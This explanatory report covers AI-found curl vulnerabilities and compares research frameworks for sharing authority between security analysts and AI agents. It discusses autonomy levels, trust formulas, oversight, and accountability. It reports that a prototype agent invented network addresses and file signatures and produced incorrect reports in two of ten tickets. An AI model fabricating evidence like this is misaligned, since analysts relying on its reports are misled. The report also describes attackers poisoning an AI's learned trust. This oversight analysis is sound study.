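A reproducer is the most effective way to avoid argument about whether a fault exists, and maintainers can turn it into a permanent test for the repair. AI has made reproducers much easier to produce, and Stenberg says they are often good. However, they don't show how severe a fault is. AI models often find combinations of curl's options that cause a fault but that nobody is likely to use, and a reproducer for such a fault still works.

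Even an incomplete proposed fix saves maintainers work, because it shows them where the finder thinks the fault is. Some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone on the curl team had to study the long report and write the fix. Maintainers also can't accept a patch just because the reproducer stops failing, as the patch that would have introduced a vulnerability shows.

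Finders can remove duplicates among their own findings, but they can't see what others have reported privately. This becomes a bigger problem as more people run similar tools on the same code. In response, the curl team has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public since 26 October, so anyone can see what is already known and help assess it. Attackers can see the reports too, and may have several weeks to use a flaw before the fix is released. Stenberg accepts this risk only for flaws rated below high, so the severity rating now also determines whether a flaw stays secret.

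Pacing reports keeps a project from receiving them all at once. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. The curl team had signed up for OSS Scanner, but it still received all 45 claims in one email. Stenberg then entered them into the project's public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team. Pacing spreads the work out but doesn't reduce it, and while a report is delayed, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it.

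### Why repair remains slow

Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours or days and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw, whereas the Netty maintainer says that the fix is the hard part. They may both be right, because the curl team mostly assesses reports itself, while Netty's maintainers received reports that Microsoft had already checked. Removing the assessment bottleneck may have made the work of fixing flaws more noticeable to them.

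Even quick fixes take time when there are many of them. Thirteen days after the OSS Scanner email, the curl team had not yet addressed 11 of the bugs it listed. The workload is also growing beyond curl. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 CVEs published in 2026 by 29 October, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025.

Anthropic plans to give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes the details. The current deadline is 90 days. For reports sent from January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The case for shorter deadlines is that attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, so keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time than it used to. But if maintainers can't meet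 a deadline, attackers will be able to read about a flaw that users have no way to patch.

Experts employed by the finder could therefore do more good by helping to repair confirmed flaws than by confirming more candidates. Anthropic's policy offers to work with maintainers on a finished fix. The maintainers would still have to review and release the fix, but they would start with a patch that someone had tested against their code.

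## Frameworks for dividing authority between analysts and AI

Open-source maintainers have clear authority over a reported flaw, because only they can release the fix. A SOC has to decide whether an AI may close an alert or disable an account without asking an analyst. Researchers have proposed several frameworks for dividing that authority but have tested only parts of them, mostly in simulations.

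### Who acts

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, inspired by the scale engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | Nothing | Investigates and responds by hand |
| 1: assisted | Scores alerts and recommends actions | Makes every decision |
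| 2: semi-autonomous | Prepares a response and waits | Approves or rejects critical actions |
| 3: conditionally autonomous | Carries out defined tasks, such as removing phishing emails | Supervises, and handles cases the AI finds uncertain or new |
| 4: fully autonomous | Contains attacks, starts recovery and updates its own detection models | Audits decisions and sets policy |

Mohsin and colleagues also link the levels to analysts' roles. Tier 1 analysts work in or on the loop, tier 2 analysts on the loop, and tier 3 analysts mostly out of it, hunting for attackers and overseeing the AI. This fits badly with the rest of the framework, which gives the AI very little autonomy in investigating previously unknown flaws, even though that is typical tier 3 work. They also describe Level 2 as "on the loop", although the AI waits for approval. A SOC could avoid both problems by first setting a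 level for each type of action, then deciding which analysts supervise it.

*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade et al., 2025) lists 29 SOC functions and classifies each by the kind of thinking it needs, how much attention it takes, and whether it involves one analyst, a team, or the SOC together with the rest of the business. It describes routine data extraction as a good candidate for automation because the task needs little thought, whereas choosing a remedy needs slow reasoning by a team.

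They then propose four kinds of agent. An Assistant makes recommendations, an Auto-Pilot carries out scripted actions, a Companion reasons alongside the analyst, and an Operator decides and acts within set limits.

The mental effort a task takes is a poor predictor of how much harm a mistake can do. Yaich and colleagues list executing cyber actions among the undemanding tasks that suit automation, but disabling an account takes one click and can stop payroll. Automating that step is safe only if someone has already chosen the action carefully.

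Yaich and colleagues' most practical idea is a thirtieth function, agent collaboration and oversight. Tier 1 analysts might approve the triage or containment an agent proposes, while more senior staff would design the agents' limits. If oversight is a separate job, managers have to find time for it, and the earlier queueing examples show how quickly reviews pile up when they don't. Yaich and colleagues based their list of functions on current practice and had experts review it, but left testing the agents and the oversight function to future work.

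### What changes the level of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues let the AI's autonomy increase as analysts come to trust it. They score a task's complexity (C), its risk (R) and trust in the AI (T) from 0 to 1, and calculate autonomy as

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Human involvement is 1 − A. Trust is a weighted average of three things: how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed, and how certain it is.

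Suppose both weights are 0.5, and disabling an account scores 0.4 for complexity and 0.8 for risk. If trust is 0.5, autonomy is 0.7, which corresponds to Level 3. If trust is complete, autonomy is 1 however risky the action. A worse problem is that, if the trust score weights its components equally, an AI that explains itself perfectly and reports no uncertainty gets a trust score of 0.67 even if its past performance scores zero. Its autonomy for the same action is then 0.8, which is still Level 3.

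Mohsin and colleagues do not estimate the weights from data, so the formula is more useful as a list of considerations than as a way to set permissions. A SOC that used it should first require a minimum catch rate on known attacks. The formula also does not account for delay. Under the earlier approval formula, a fast-moving attack can be a reason to let the AI act at once, but under this one higher risk never increases autonomy. It also does not allow for an AI that acts immediately while an analyst reviews every action afterwards.

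To support the framework, Mohsin and colleagues used an AI assistant called CyberAlly in war games at a simulated port. Teams of four attackers and ten defenders took part. The attackers tried to falsify depth-sensor readings and disrupt a conveyor belt and driverless trains. At first, analysts checked everything CyberAlly flagged. By the final scenario, it handled most routine work under supervision. False positives fell from 70% to 35%, typical investigations from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

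The war games show that a team can connect such an assistant to SOC tools and extend its permissions in stages, but not that the five levels caused the improvement. Mohsin and colleagues describe no comparison group that faced the same attacks without CyberAlly or with its autonomy held constant. They call misclassifications rare without giving a rate, and they mention that analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks. The fall in false positives also doesn't measure how many attacks CyberAlly missed.

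Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, let control change hands within a single case. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *A2C*, distinguish three modes:

- **Automation:** the AI decides without a person.
- **Augmentation:** a person decides, using information or advice from the AI.
- **Collaboration:** a person and the AI jointly investigate a case that has no clear answer.

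A component called the rejector first checks whether a case resembles the AI's training data. If it does, a classifier decides. Otherwise the case goes to an expert, who can start a joint investigation if the evidence is still inconclusive. Because the AI controls which cases reach the expert, the expert may never see an attack that closely resembles familiar cases.

The expert also sees the probabilities the classifier would have assigned to each answer. This is questionable, because the rejector has just flagged the case as unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Microsoft's phishing trial suggests that a wrong verdict can make people miss attacks they would otherwise have caught.

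Tariq and colleagues tested the modes with simulated experts on three image datasets and one network-attack dataset. On the network data, automation scored 33%, deferral to an expert 35%, and collaboration up to 96%. These scores mostly reflect how the researchers set up the test. About two-thirds of the cases were attack types the classifier had never seen, so automation could not have scored much above 33%. The expert knew some of these types, but they made up only about 3% of all cases, and the researchers assumed that collaboration would succeed on the rest between 50% and 100% of the time.

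The rejector's measured accuracy on the network data was 96%, but the benefit of collaboration is an assumption. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4 played both the analyst and the AI collaborator and scored up to 85.7% on unseen attacks. That is six correct answers out of seven, as there was only one example of each of seven attack types.

Collaboration is also rare in published research. In their May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues classified 55 of the 87 core studies as automation, 25 as augmentation and seven as collaboration. No second person coded the studies independently. The seven include L2DHF, whose analyst was simulated, and the eSentire study, in which analysts mostly asked GPT-4 to explain commands or help with writing. There may be fewer than seven under CSIRO's original definition of collaboration, which the survey broadened to include systems that learn from analysts' feedback.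 The survey covers research papers, so it does not show how often analysts and AI collaborate in working SOCs.

### What evidence the AI has to supply

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations*, base authority on the available evidence and the impact of the action. The AI has to explain its verdict, state its uncertainty, and list the data sources and period it covered. It also suggests a check that could prove the verdict wrong and estimates what a proposed action would disrupt. It may summarise evidence and recommend actions, but may act by itself only when the risk is low and the limits are tight.

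They describe six ways that reliance on AI can fail. The examples here apply them to suspicious logins.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Data quality break | The sign-in log stops recording which device was used |
| Distribution shift | A new remote-access service makes ordinary logins look foreign |
| Adversarial evasion | An intruder connects from the employee's home city |
| Learned shortcut | The model treats every administrator's login as suspicious |
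| Mismatch between training and use | The live system supplies different data fields from those used in training |
| Automation bias | An analyst locks the account although a manager has confirmed the trip |

An attacker can also target the analysts' trust. Chowdhury and Tanvir warn that someone could stage incidents that turn out to be harmless, so that analysts' labels teach the AI to ignore the same pattern in a real attack.

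They propose five measures beyond precision and recall: calibration error, performance when the AI may decline to answer, analysts' ratings of the evidence, how often and why analysts override the AI, and decision time together with the cost of errors. A common way to calculate calibration error is to group verdicts by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

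ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, and N is the total. Suppose 900 verdicts have 99% confidence and are right 99% of the time, while 100 have 90% confidence but are right only 60% of the time. The calibration error is 3%, even though confidence in the second group is 30 percentage points too high.

A low override rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the AI is usually right or that analysts have stopped checking it. Planted errors would reveal whether analysts are still checking, but the five measures do not include them.

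Chowdhury and Tanvir propose more specific rules than the other researchers for when to take authority away from the AI. If overrides suddenly increase or the mix of alerts changes, the SOC restricts the AI or returns to fixed rules while it looks for the cause. It restores automation only after replaying recent traffic and checking the repaired system. The paper reports no experiments testing this proposal.

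Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, want the AI to learn from the analyst, much as an apprentice would. Their design works in a cycle:

1. The analyst gives the agent a subtask, such as searching logs for signs of misuse.
2. The agent returns an answer with its reasons and evidence.
3. The analyst accepts the answer, questions it or corrects it, and the system records the exchange.
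4. A researcher working in the SOC notes knowledge that analysts use but rarely put into words.
5. The researcher removes exchanges that contain errors, and the rest help train the next version of the agent.

The fifth step matters because an uncorrected mistake could affect many later cases. But a researcher may not recognise an error that the analyst and the agent share. Albanese and colleagues suggest several measures, including the number of exchanges an analyst needs to get useful information. That number would fall if the agent improved, but also if analysts started accepting its answers sooner.

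So far, the group has tested a much simpler agent on ten tickets from a university SOC, comparing its output with manual investigations. The agent found relevant threat information in eight cases. In the other two, it invented details such as network addresses or file signatures, looked them up in real tools and produced incorrect reports. The researchers could see this because the system logged every lookup. With only ten tickets, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%.

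Albanese and colleagues did not compare the agent's speed with analysts' under controlled conditions. The prototype also did not learn from corrections, so the case tests whether an agent can gather evidence but not whether it can become a better apprentice. The researchers' claim that the full framework would have greatly improved the response to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2016 attack on the Democratic National Committee is speculation.

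### One suspected account takeover, two reviews

The frameworks can lead to different reviews of the 02:14 login. Suppose the AI has a good record and operates at Level 3 under the framework of Mohsin and colleagues. The table compares the review the login would get under that framework with the one Chowdhury and Tanvir recommend.

| Stage | Mohsin and colleagues, Level 3 | Chowdhury and Tanvir |
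|---|---|---|
| The AI thinks the employee is travelling | It may dismiss the alert because it matches past harmless ones | It should avoid closing the alert unless confidence is high, and should flag missing mail records |
| The login remains ambiguous | It sends the case to an analyst | The SOC asks for another proof of identity, checks with her manager or temporarily reduces her access |
| A forwarding rule points to a takeover | It locks the account if the SOC classes the incident as low-risk, and otherwise asks an analyst | An analyst confirms a password reset and the cancellation of open sessions |
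| The SOC has contained the account | An analyst can reverse the action | The SOC records what the AI recommended, what the analyst did and why |

The main difference is in the third row. Under the first framework, an AI with a good record can be allowed to lock an account without prior approval. Under the second, an analyst has to confirm the response even if the AI has been reliable for months. The outcome also depends on how the SOC classifies account takeovers, because Mohsin and colleagues don't define a low-risk incident precisely. If the SOC classifies every takeover as critical, both frameworks require a person's decision.

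Chowdhury and Tanvir's approach favours an extra identity check over an immediate lockout, which protects an employee who really is travelling. But it may be too slow once the forwarding rule appears because, based on the earlier approval figures, waiting does far more harm than it prevents on an ordinary account.

The second framework is stronger at the first stage. Requiring missing mail records to be flagged would alert the SOC to a gap that a good overall record can hide. A SOC could combine the two approaches by requiring complete evidence before the AI closes an alert and letting it take easily reversible actions without approval.

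### Who answers for errors

The frameworks cover who may act more fully than who is responsible when something goes wrong. Mohsin and colleagues want to keep critical decisions, such as shutting down a service, under human oversight. Chowdhury and Tanvir want a record of every recommendation and override. *AI for Cyber Operations*, a George Mason University project page from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, states that analysts "remain responsible" when agents assist them.

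Holding the analyst responsible is reasonable when they review a case before anyone acts. It is less fair when the AI locks an account automatically and the analyst on duty first hears about it from the employee. In that case, it makes more sense to hold whoever gave the AI permission to lock accounts responsible. The organisation has to assign this responsibility beforehand, because a log can only establish what happened.

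The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

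Most SOC tools probably fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure and utilities such as electricity and water, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An AI that only triages alerts is therefore unlikely to be high-risk on this ground, even at a power company. A tool that also controls physical equipment could be high-risk, as could one that an employer uses to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, a use the Act lists separately.

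The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. An organisation with a high-risk system needs to check which date applies.

Ndichu and colleagues group the Act with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as general guidance that is not tailored to SOC automation. The point about tailoring is fair, but the Act is binding on the systems it covers, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a more specific Cyber AI Profile, which covers both the use of AI in cyber defence and the protection of AI systems. The profile is also voluntary, as are NIST's incident response recommendations described earlier.

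In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber agencies and their partners published principles for using AI, including AI agents, in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend human oversight and ways for the AI to fail safely. CyberAlly acted on such systems in Mohsin and colleagues' war games when it isolated industrial controllers during the attack on the trains. Mistakes there could endanger people, so the case for human approval is stronger than it is for an ordinary email account.

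Keeping a person in the loop does not satisfy an organisation's other legal duties. Britain's regulator, for example, fined Capita for failing to protect personal data, and slow containment was part of that failure.
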